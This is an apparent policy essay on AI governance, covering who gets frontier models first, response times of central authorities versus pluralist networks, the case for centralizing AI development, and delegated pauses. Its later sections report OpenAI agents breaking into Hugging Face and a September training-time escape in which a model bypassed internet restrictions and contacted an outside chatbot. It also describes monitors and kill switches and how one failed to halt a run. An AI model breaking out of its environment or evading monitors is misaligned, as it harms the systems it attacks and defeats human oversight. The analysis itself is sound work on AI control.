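The agents in all three experiments wanted the same outcome, unlike institutions in a dispute. No agent stood to lose revenue if the team succeeded, and none had a secret to keep from the others. The teams therefore did not have to deal with unwilling members, as the network in the quorum example did. This also makes the central arrangement look better, because no subordinate agent had a reason to hide a failure from its coordinator, as local officials did in Wuhan. An experiment closer to the dispute would give each agent a different employer, with its own secrets and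 losses to avoid, and then time how long the team took to agree to stop something.

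## Who gets the strongest tools first

In the running example, a central authority whose AI speeds up everything but approval responds in 7.5 days, while a network with a quorum of six and the same tools responds in 5.3 days. If only the authority has the tools, the network takes 11.5 days and becomes the slower of the two. If only the network has them, the authority takes 30 days. Access to the tools can therefore change which one is faster, even if the approval rules and quorum stay the same.

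Governments, AI developers and the public get new models at different times, partly because some can buy and install software faster than others and partly because of decisions to hold back the strongest models.

### Government offices

Most US federal agencies have taken up AI more slowly than private companies. Between 2017 and 2023, AI jobs rose from 0.5% to 2% of private-sector job postings but stayed near 0.25% of public-sector postings. In a late 2024 Amazon Web Services survey of 839 technology decision-makers in government, education, health care and non-profits, only 12% said their organization had adopted generative AI. In a national survey published by the National Bureau of Economic Research, more than 28% of American adults used it at work. The two surveys measured different things, and a person can use a chatbot long before their employer buys one, so the comparison gives only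 a rough idea of the gap.

Agencies pay less than technology companies, keep much of their data in old systems and must put software through long security reviews. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the rest of the government, reportedly wanted the code editor Cursor for its programmers. It chose another product because Cursor had no plans to go through the required authorization.

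The armed forces and intelligence agencies are the exception. By August 2023 the Department of Defense accounted for 82% of the $675 million that federal agencies had committed to AI contracts, although it has usually spent less than half of the federal technology budget. *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, a briefing for Congress by Harris and Cho, describes contracts worth up to $200 million each that the department signed with four AI companies in July 2025. Anthropic says it was the first developer to put its models on classified networks, in June 2024. A central authority may therefore have strong tools for a military response and weak ones for noticing an outbreak or reviewing a new AI model.

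These figures are one to three years old, and civilian use has grown. Civilian agencies disclosed more than twice as many AI uses in 2024 as in 2023. But newer purchasing rules add work. According to Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026), companies that sell language models through GSA must, from October 19, 2026, report changes to the model, pass some duties on to their subcontractors and plan for the end of the contract. Contractors are responsible even for models they did not build. These terms probably slow purchases, but they also make it less likely that a model will change without the agency knowing.

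An agency can also lose a tool it already has. After President Trump's order of February 27, 2026, to stop using Anthropic's products, GSA removed them from USAi.gov, a site that offers AI models to agencies. GSA put them back only after a judge suspended the order on March 26. A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon had left civilian offices without one of the leading models for about a month.

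### Developers and their chosen partners

A developer can use a model for its own research, programming and security work as soon as the model is useful. Everyone else waits while the company tests it, adds safeguards and decides who gets access. Developers seldom publish how long this wait lasts, but the staged releases of 2026 give a minimum.

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, to about 50 partners in a programme called Project Glasswing. The public got a model of the same class, Fable 5, about two months later, on June 9. Anthropic's own staff had access before the partners did.

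| Model (2026) | Who got it first | What others got |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April | About 50 Glasswing partners | Fable 5, with safeguards, in June |
| Mythos 5, June | A small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers | Fable 5, with safeguards |
| GPT-5.6, June | A small group of partners whose names OpenAI gave the government | General release cleared after 12 days |
| Mythos 5.1, September | A group of US organizations | Wider access still under discussion with the US government |
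| GPT-6 Astra's full cyber functions, September | A small group of testers | A version that refuses advanced hacking requests |

Axios reported the limit on access to Astra's cyber functions, and OpenAI said it planned to admit more users over time. Such limits are meant to let defenders repair software before attackers have an equally good tool for breaking it. The partners admitted first form a small pluralist network with a head start. But the developer picks them, sometimes with the government, so a newspaper, a small hospital or a critic of the developer is unlikely to be among them.

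### Everyone else

People outside these groups can use the released models, but safeguards may block the work an emergency requires, as Hugging Face found when commercial models refused to analyse the attack on it. They can use open-weight models instead, but these trail the best closed ones. In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated the lag at about 4 months. The UK AI Security Institute estimates a lag of 4 to 7 months for cyber tasks.

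That lag slows independent watchers, but it also protects them. Criminals can download an open-weight model as easily as defenders can, and nobody can add safeguards to the criminals' copies or switch them off. If the institute's estimate is right, the 50 Glasswing partners had 4 to 7 months to fix the flaws that Mythos Preview could find, after which anyone could look for the same flaws with an unsupervised model.

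Access to a closed model can also end at short notice. When the Commerce Department's order took Fable 5 offline in June, defenders lost it along with everyone else. In *Industry and academia call on administration to free Anthropic’s AI model*, Kelley (2026) reports that more than 30 people from companies and universities signed a letter asking for its return, partly because they needed it to patch weaknesses in networks. The central authority's quick response had slowed some members of the pluralist network who were working on the same danger.

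Governments may give up the open-weight route. The CHINA FIREWALL Act, introduced in the US House on October 1, would bar Chinese open-weight models from government devices. Those models include GLM-5.2, which Hugging Face turned to.

### Whether a government can demand earlier access

No US law appears to have forced a developer to hand over a model before release. The government has used laws that let it collect information, restrict sales or exclude a supplier, and it has asked for early access while holding those powers. China's government has a clearer legal basis for demanding access, because the country's 2017 National Intelligence Law obliges organizations to support state intelligence work. Outsiders can't tell how often it has used the law to obtain an unreleased model.

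The nearest American equivalent is the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. Boak (2024), in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*, describes its first use on AI, when the Biden administration required developers to report their safety test results. Officials got the results but no early use of the models, and Trump later repealed the order behind the requirement.

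*What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (Grantham-Philips, 2026) covers a dispute in which the Pentagon raised the same law. Anthropic already supplied the Pentagon, so the dispute was about the company's limits on weapons and surveillance, not early access. Harris and Cho list no order under the Defense Production Act among the steps that followed. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk under two statutes and began removing its products, rather than compelling it to supply its models on the Pentagon's terms.

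Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9. In California, a judge suspended one supply chain risk designation after 17 days and struck it down permanently on August 27. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the judge found in that ruling that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking out. But on September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one.

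The statute at issue in California concerns what an "adversary" might do to a military system, while the one before the D.C. Circuit covers "any person", as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains. The appeals court therefore did not need to find bad intent. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), it relied on Claude's refusal of some requests from researchers at a government agency and on Anthropic's objection that its terms of use ruled out an operation the department was considering. The dissenting judge thought this statute required malice too.

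The court's majority also called it a harmless error that the department had skipped steps the law requires before it cuts off a supplier. An executive that can skip such steps without losing in court acts sooner, but without the check those steps were meant to provide. Anthropic had challenged the ruling by mid-November.

The Pentagon lost access to a leading model in the dispute, but it could manage without that model because by May 1 it had eight other suppliers for its classified systems. Excluding a company puts pressure on its rivals only while there are several of them. If one developer were far ahead, excluding it would hurt the government more than the developer.

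Export controls have the opposite limitation, since they can take a model away from others but don't give the government a copy. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thinks the June order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 probably rested on rules that let the Commerce Department impose a licence requirement by letter. The legal basis is plausible but uncertain, because a customer who uses a model over the internet never receives the model. The House passed a bill in January to extend export rules to remote use, which suggests many members doubted the existing rules covered it. Rozenshtein also notes that limiting the weights, a model's trained parameters, to Americans and permanent residents could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the flaw.

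### Voluntary early access

Ten days before that order, Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It tells agencies to design a voluntary framework with developers. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models have strong enough cyber abilities for the framework to cover. Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model, and work with officials to choose those partners. The order rules out any mandatory licence or permit, and Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have created one without existing statutory authority or a new law.

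Developers had reason to doubt that the framework was fully voluntary. On June 26, two weeks after the order against Anthropic, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes the company's objection that such a process should not "become the long-term default". On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these events amount to licensing by threat. The centre is a left-leaning advocacy group and a critic of Trump, but it accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It worries most about favouritism, such as a president giving one political party early access before an election.

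The administration finished its framework for testing AI models in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders could not tell which models the framework covered or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

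enikos.gr's *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*, a Greek summary of a Politico report, says the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. The institute did not get Mythos 5.1, though it tested GPT-6 Astra before release. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, describes the exclusive American preview as moving decisions about access from open politics into national security. The preview affects response time because it lets one central authority notice a fault sooner but makes a well-funded independent team wait longer before it can do so.

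The exchange makes sense only if American testers can use the extra time. The Commerce Department's model-testing centre has $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and no permanent head, according to América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, an Associated Press report in Spanish. The NSA has far more money and staff, but its role in the framework concerns cyber abilities. Testing for biological dangers or for models that deceive their users would depend more on the smaller centre.

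Congress may make the request mandatory. The American AI Security Act, introduced on November 10, would require developers to give the NSA a covered model before release, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The agency would have 30 days to review it and could take 30 more. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model, which would limit the queue that would otherwise build up at a single reviewer. As of mid-November, the bill was still in committee.

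### What a head start is worth

Suppose capability means the length of task a model can finish by itself, and that it doubles every 4 months. A group 4 months behind the leaders then has half their capability. When the leaders' model can do an eight-hour job, the group's model can do a four-hour one.

If capability instead doubled every two weeks, the same 4 months would contain about 8.7 doublings, and the leaders would be roughly 410 times ahead. When their model could do an eight-hour job, the followers' model could do a job that takes little more than a minute.

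| Head start | Leader's advantage, doubling every 4 months | Leader's advantage, doubling every 2 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 12 days (GPT-5.6's limited release) | 1.07 times | 1.8 times |
| 30 days (longest government preview) | 1.2 times | 4.4 times |
| 60 days (longest review under the November bill) | 1.4 times | 19 times |
| 4 months (open-weight lag) | 2 times | 410 times |
| 7 months (upper estimate for cyber tasks) | 3.4 times | 38,000 times |

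Doubling a model's capability does not halve an organization's response time, because a better model does not speed up steps that wait for a signature or a quorum. At the slower pace, most of these head starts therefore matter less than the delays inside each organization. A government that takes a year to buy software loses far more from that delay than it gains from a 30-day preview, because capability doubles three times in that year.

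The figures in the faster column also depend on the lag staying the same length while everything else speeds up. Open-weight developers would have AI researchers too, and if their lag shrank from 4 months to two weeks, they would again have half the leaders' capability. But they would be using weaker models to catch up, and no AI can shorten the time it takes to build a data centre by nearly that much. A lag set by law doesn't shrink unless the law changes. At the faster pace, the 30-day preview, a modest advantage when officials designed it, would leave everyone outside the developer and the government with less than a quarter of their capability.

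## What faster decisions do to the case for centralizing AI development

The faster capability grows, the more each day of delay costs. People who want advanced AI under a single authority build their argument on this:

1. Takeoff will be fast, so a danger can get out of control within weeks.
2. Independent firms, courts, regulators and researchers need longer than that to notice the danger and act together.
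3. A central authority can act in time.
4. So governments should put advanced AI under one authority before takeoff begins.

AI decision tools can shorten the response times of central authorities or pluralist networks, so they could strengthen or weaken steps 2 and 3 of the argument for centralizing. Takeoff speed remains a separate question. The argument also requires that the authority be willing to act, and that the harm it prevents outweigh the harm it could do with so much power.

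Experts disagree about whether takeoff will be fast. Farrell and Shalizi's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute argues that the Singularity, the point at which some expect technology to race beyond human control, began two centuries ago with the Industrial Revolution, and that AI is another stage of that long and messy change. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks AI could help find better ways of training models as early as 2027, and that development might then outpace the methods for supervising it. But he attributes the acceleration OpenAI saw in 2026 mainly to long-term investment in research and computing power, and less to automation.

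### Doublings during a response

The cost of a delay depends on how quickly capability doubles:

doublings during a response = response time / doubling time

While an authority is responding, AI capability grows by a factor of 2 raised to the number of doublings in that time. If capability doubles every 4 months, it grows by about 19% during a 30-day response. If it doubles every 5 days, it doubles six times in those 30 days, and the AI is 64 times as capable by the time the authority acts. At that rate, a 3-day response would limit the growth to about 50%.

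The doubling time may also shrink while officials deliberate, which would hurt slow responses much more than quick ones. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, starting at 5 days, a 30-day response contains 8.7 doublings instead of six, and capability grows more than 400-fold. For a 3-day response, the change makes almost no difference.

The number of capability doublings before someone acts measures how far AI has advanced, not how much harm it has done. Nobody can recall a model after its parameters are published, even if capability has not advanced since. The break-in at Hugging Face took three days, too little time for AI to advance much at an ordinary pace of progress.

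### Five cases

The cases below assume that a response comes in time if capability has not doubled since the danger began. The response times come from the running example, with a quorum of six out of ten. Where the tools favour the authority, it does every step ten times faster, including approval, and the network has no AI. Where they favour the network, it has 100 watchers and faster members, while the authority still needs 5 days for approval. The last case adds a human floor, the least time people need to read the evidence, argue and commit themselves, however good their software is.

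| Case | Authority | Network | In time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 4 months, tools favour the centre | 3 days, 0.03 doublings | 11.5 days, 0.1 doublings | Both |
| Doubling every 4 months, tools favour the network | 7.5 days, 0.06 doublings | 2.3 days, 0.02 doublings | Both |
| Doubling every 5 days, tools favour the centre | 3 days, 0.6 doublings | 11.5 days, 2.3 doublings | Authority |
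| Doubling every 5 days, tools favour the network | 7.5 days, 1.5 doublings | 2.3 days, 0.5 doublings | Network |
| Doubling every day, human floor of 2 days | 2 days, 2 doublings | 2 days, 2 doublings | Neither |

If capability doubles every 4 months, the argument for centralizing fails at step 2, because the network is quick enough whichever side the tools speed up more. Even without AI, the authority takes 30 days and a network whose members must all act takes 32.3 days, both about a quarter of the doubling time.

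At a doubling every 5 days, the case for centralizing depends on whether the tools speed up the centre or the network more. The case holds if they help the centre as much as the table assumes. That requires approval to speed up as much as paperwork does, and the military's experience with targeting suggests that it doesn't. If the tools favour the network, the same reasoning about speed supports dispersal.

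That reversal depends on the quorum. If all ten members must act, the network with AI needs 6.5 days, or 1.3 doublings, and is also too late. The case for centralization is therefore strongest for dangers that a single defector can release, because every member must then act.

When AI capability doubles every day, neither a central authority nor a pluralist network can respond in time, because capability quadruples before people commit to a decision. Centralizing AI development would not change that. Only a decision people had made beforehand could take effect soon enough.

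### What a single project does to the clock

Most writers who discuss centralizing mean a single national AI project. Much of Forethought's reasoning about such a project concerns time. Forethought guesses that the project would do net harm, but stresses that the overall balance is very unclear and that nobody should be confident that centralizing would be good.

Pooling the West's computing power could lengthen the American lead over China, which would give the project time to slow down later, when AI is between human-level and far beyond it and safety work is most valuable. But pooling would also speed up AI progress. If it cut the doubling time from 5 days to 4, there would be 1.9 doublings during the authority's 7.5-day response instead of 1.5, and the authority would have to respond in 6 days to get back to 1.5.

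Centralizing might not increase the lead over China, since China might centralize in response. Forethought adds that if leaders set up a single project to beat China, they would find it politically harder to pause at the crucial time. An authority that could stop a training run in 3 days has no speed advantage over a network if it never gives the order. The order would also stop only the models the authority controls, so it would not bind a foreign thief who had stolen one. Forethought thinks that one project would probably be harder to steal from than several, but would also attract more serious attempts.

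*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, by Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse, describes what such a project would need to be safe, without taking a position on whether to centralize. One clear advantage she sees over several companies is that a single project could set one list of thresholds for pausing without worrying that a less cautious rival would overtake it. By contrast, Anthropic's safety policy lets the company lower its requirements if a rival with weaker safeguards is outpacing it.

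In her design, any member of the technical staff who suspects an extreme and imminent risk can halt a training run. One contact person carries out the halt and does not interact with the model beforehand, in case it has learned to manipulate people. Longer halts need more senior approval. The staff member might have to justify the halt to the compliance and risk teams within an hour, and to the project's board and a senior official a few hours later. The president can also order a halt.

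Restarting is much harder than stopping. The team has to present a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe in a particular setting, and the board decides. Moving a model to a new stage, such as using it inside the project, requires a supermajority of the board. In Sah and Stiglitz's terms, this approval process is a hierarchy, while the process for stopping is a polyarchy.

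Letting everyone stop the work means losing time to false alarms. If a project has 500 technical staff and each wrongly calls a halt one day in 1,000, somebody will stop a run about every two days. These halts use up about 2% of the project's time if a senior colleague can clear each one within an hour, and about a third if each lasts a day. Hastings-Woodhouse also worries that an employee might use safety as a pretext for sabotage, and requiring senior approval early on limits that risk too.

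Her model for urgent reporting is CRITIC, a system the US government set up in 1959 to get warnings to the president. In its first year, it cut the time that critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one, without any AI. Those eight and a half hours would be a trivial part of a 30-day response, but they would equal 0.7 doublings if capability doubled every 12 hours.

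Much of the speed in this design comes from junior staff who can act before their superiors have decided. So a central authority can be quick by giving up some of its control, at least over when to stop.

### Faster mistakes

Supporters of quick government argue that in an emergency, almost any response is better than none. In late 2024, biologists warned about mirror life, hypothetical bacteria built from mirror-image molecules that immune systems might not recognize. About two years later, governments apparently still have not banned it. If technology advanced ten times as fast, a two-year delay would span twenty years of progress at today's rate.

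Supporters also point to Operation Warp Speed, the 2020 programme in which the US government paid companies to start making Covid-19 vaccines before the trials had finished. But the same government includes the Food and Drug Administration, which they criticize as slow to allow tests and approve the vaccines. The government was quick to spend money but slow to certify safety.

Opponents of centralization reply that a leader whom nobody can refuse can carry out foolish decisions as quickly as wise ones. Faster decisions also leave more mistakes in force unless correction speeds up too. Suppose one major decision in ten is a mistake and outsiders need 60 days to expose and reverse it. An authority that makes a major decision every 30 days then has an average of 0.2 uncorrected mistakes in force. If it makes one every 3 days, the average rises to two. To return to 0.2, outsiders would have to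 correct each mistake within 6 days.

This objection is weaker against halts than against launches. Even if the government's order over Fable 5 was a mistake, network defenders lost the model for only nineteen days. Publishing a dangerous model's parameters can never be undone, however quickly the mistake is recognized. An authority that halts quickly but launches slowly, as in Hastings-Woodhouse's design, avoids much of the danger of hasty mistakes while keeping most of the benefit of speed.

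### Abuse at the same speed

An executive that can take over every AI company's computers in three days to stop a dangerous model can take them over just as quickly to use against its opponents. Fisher argues that much of what restrains leaders today is not written into law. Officials refuse to carry out illegal orders or tell the press about them, and most soldiers would not fire on civilians, but an executive that automates these jobs removes that restraint.

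Part of the delay in approving and carrying out decisions comes from people who can object to them. A minister who replaces ten reviewers with software saves days but also removes ten people who might have objected. Someone who measures only response time would miss that loss.

Fisher doesn't think new laws would be enough, because an executive with far better AI than its overseers could outmanoeuvre them. He wants legislatures and courts to use AI to oversee the executive on a larger scale, with people still in charge. He would judge the result by whether democracy would survive the election of a would-be tyrant.

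Recent cases show how fast courts can act without that help. Courts suspended President Biden's vaccination rule in one day and one of the Pentagon's designations of Anthropic in 17 days, but the permanent ruling in the Anthropic case came 171 days after the company sued. If AI capability doubles every 4 months, it goes through about 0.14 doublings in 17 days. If it doubles every 5 days, it goes through 3.4 doublings in 17 days and 34 in 171 days. A court that suspends first and gives full reasons later might therefore keep up with an executive that acts within weeks, but a final ruling would come far too late in a fast takeoff.

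AI could help judges read the record and draft an interim order sooner, but somebody still has to bring the case, and people outside a secret national project might not know there is anything to challenge. Similarly, Forethought argues that with a single project, fewer independent experts would be able to find secret loyalties, which are hidden instructions that make an AI system serve one person or faction.

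A centralized project could have built-in checks, and Hastings-Woodhouse wants Congress to give her proposed board binding legal authority. Forethought doubts such checks would hold, because they would depend on policy, whereas competing companies have to restrain one another to survive. Once a project had enormous power, its leaders might ignore the board. Forethought also admits that power may concentrate even with several projects, in which case merging them would do less additional damage.

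### Clearing out officials before the AI arrives

Some people have instead concluded from the prospect of fast takeoff that the existing government should be shrunk now. In *Should AGI-preppers embrace DOGE?*, Farrell recalls talking to someone close to DOGE before it was fully under way. Farrell suggested that removing the government's ability to make decisions would leave the United States less able to act in the world. The person replied, in Farrell's paraphrase, "so what?", because AGI would arrive by late 2026.

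In late 2026, the White House is still dealing with AI through a task force of officials. Cutting staff in the expectation that AI would replace them was a poor bet if the aim was a faster response. In the 30-day example, suppose a government halves the staff who analyse and draft, so that their work takes 18 days instead of 9. If the AI arrives and does this work ten times faster than the full staff did, the response takes 21.9 days, the same as if the government had kept the full staff and used the AI. If the AI doesn't arrive, the response takes 39 days instead of 30.

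A defender of the cuts could say that with fewer officials, each approval would need fewer signatures. Suppose the cuts take 2 days off approval. The government then gains 2 days if the AI arrives and loses 7 if it doesn't, so the cuts save time on average only if the AI has more than about a 78% chance of arriving. This calculation leaves out the officials' role in noticing problems, which AI monitoring has not clearly replaced, and the chance that one of them would refuse an unlawful order.

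### Responses after July 20, 2026

On July 20, 2026, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face. The events that followed are a partial test of how quickly companies and governments respond.

| Date in 2026 | Response | Days after July 20 |
|---|---|---|
| August 18 | OpenAI announces that it paused part of its training for two weeks | 29 |
| September 29 | Six companies sign a voluntary accord at the White House | 71 |
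| October 1 | OpenAI resumes training after a second pause | 73 |
| November 30 | Anthropic announces a delay of at least six weeks to its next main training run | 133 |
| By December 4 | A US task force sets a deadline for the accord's outside auditor | 137 |

The table understates how fast OpenAI moved. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company immediately stopped its research systems from running frontier models that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then let each kind of work resume once it judged that work safe. The two-week pause covered reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding its results) on the latest models intended for release. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) adds that the largest planned runs stayed on hold while smaller training continued.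 Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI also began to rewrite the Preparedness Framework, its main safety document.

In September, another OpenAI model bypassed the internet restrictions on its training environment and contacted an outside chatbot. The company paused training of its most powerful models and resumed on October 1 with the models cut off from the internet, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*.

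UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic put off pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, from November to January to strengthen its safeguards. Chief executive Dario Amodei said no safety incident had caused the delay. Smaller research continued, and there was no general halt across the industry. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) relays an Axios report that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to keep some models in-house or stop training more advanced ones, but OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra a week earlier.

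The government moved more slowly. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the White House accord as voluntary. It covers internal controls, outside audits and scrutiny by company boards. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the administration was considering whether to make it binding. More than two months after the signing, officials were still setting a date for the auditor, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

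Within days of the accord, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection law, took steps toward legal action over product safety. In October the task force warned developers that they had to report and fix security incidents or face unspecified consequences. A month later it recommended that agencies limit companies' liability for such incidents for 12 months, because fear of punishment might keep companies from reporting them. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني* describes the change, citing a Bloomberg report. Even a government that can punish every company may have to give up some of that power to get information.

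The 137 days to December 4 allow just over one doubling if each takes 4 months, but 27 if each takes 5 days. OpenAI had an easier task because it was restraining only itself, while the White House had to persuade six companies with different interests. But if a fast takeoff had begun in July, a voluntary accord on this timetable would have been useless.

Records show that AI tools played a part in OpenAI's responses. An AI monitor detected the September escape, and the company says it expects models to do most of its security work soon. No record shows AI tools playing a part in the accord, the trade commission's steps or the task force's work. Officials may well have used AI to draft papers, but they spent most of the 137 days persuading companies and settling terms.

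### Powers agreed in advance

The US government took a day to get Fable 5 offline in June, but 71 days to get signatures on a voluntary accord after the July discovery. In June, the Commerce Department relied on export powers it believed it already had. Taking one model offline is also simpler than agreeing on safeguards for an industry, so the comparison is imperfect. Still, centralization cannot explain the difference, because the government was about as centralized in both cases.

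Governments and companies can deliberately create powers to act quickly in an emergency. A trigger is a rule, agreed in advance, that a certain measurement will lead to a certain action. A delegated pause lets named people or software stop work immediately, with the justification given afterwards. In both cases, people approve the power before the emergency, when they have time to argue about it.

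In the running example, an authority that speeds up everything but approval takes 7.5 days, or 2.5 if approval is given in advance. A network with the same tools, in which all ten members must act and each spends 5 days on its own approval, takes 16.7 days, or 2.1 if all ten have approved in advance. Advance approval saves the authority 5 days and the network almost 15, leaving the network 0.4 days faster. For this kind of danger, prior agreement matters more than whether people answer to one authority.

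OpenAI adopted a delegated pause policy in August. Its monitoring software aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and in the most serious cases it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the work. The teams are now expected to pause when in doubt, whereas on June 27 the on-call team let a test continue. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors.

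According to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*, the monitor detected the problem during the September escape, and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert. The run was supposed to stop automatically but did not, which left staff confused about whether to stop it themselves. They shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later.

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central switch, built since then, that stops a model within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Each research job needs the switch's permission to keep producing output, and if the switch fails, models stop. The switch would not have removed the confusion that used up much of those two and a half hours, because the 35 seconds start only after someone decides to intervene. A monitor can now also order a stop itself. In a system for long tasks, OpenAI uses a milder version, in which the monitor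 pauses the session and the user decides whether to continue.

An industry-wide limit on AI capability needs a measurement that everyone accepts. Pachocki proposed in November that developers agree not to pass a common limit until they can monitor their models better. One measure he suggests is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next piece of a text (lower is better). On OpenAI's own test, the logarithm of perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. Pachocki expects new abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.70, but says he doesn't know what they will be.

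The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomes the proposal but points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score about the same on perplexity, despite being almost three years apart. Most of the progress between them came from training after the pre-training stage, which perplexity does not capture, so a trigger based on perplexity alone would have missed it. Scores also vary with the test data and with how a model splits up text, so two developers could not directly compare their numbers.

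Voluntary triggers are also weak because a member of the network can change its mind when the time comes to act. Amodei therefore wants federal law to require risk assessments before training, independent testing and outside assessors working inside each company, with a regulator able to block a dangerous release. The regulator would be a central authority, but its power over the separate developers would be narrow. Rivals would still watch one another, and the regulator would own no model to misuse. Proponents of a single project can answer that a law covers only the dangers its drafters imagined, and that a fast takeoff will produce others. That seems right, and it is the best remaining argument for an authority with wide discretion, provided that the human part of its decisions is fast enough.

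If the minimum decision time is too long, the monitor must stop the work by itself, and the outcome depends on its judgment. At OpenAI, the monitor is another AI model. If it misses the same dangers as the model it watches, and it controls a single switch for all of a country's AI, those dangers would go undetected everywhere. Using monitors from several developers, each able to stop the work, would reduce that risk but cause more false alarms.

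Even a centralized national authority cannot order a halt abroad. If the United States and China each put AI under one authority, they would form a network of two with a quorum of two. With the waiting times assumed earlier, if each took 3 days on average, both would have acted after an average of 4.5 days, provided both were willing. In September, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice premier, talked about a mechanism by which each government would urgently warn the other if a serious AI incident occurred. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reports that the mechanism was not yet working in mid-November, and that the two governments still relied largely on direct contact between senior officials.
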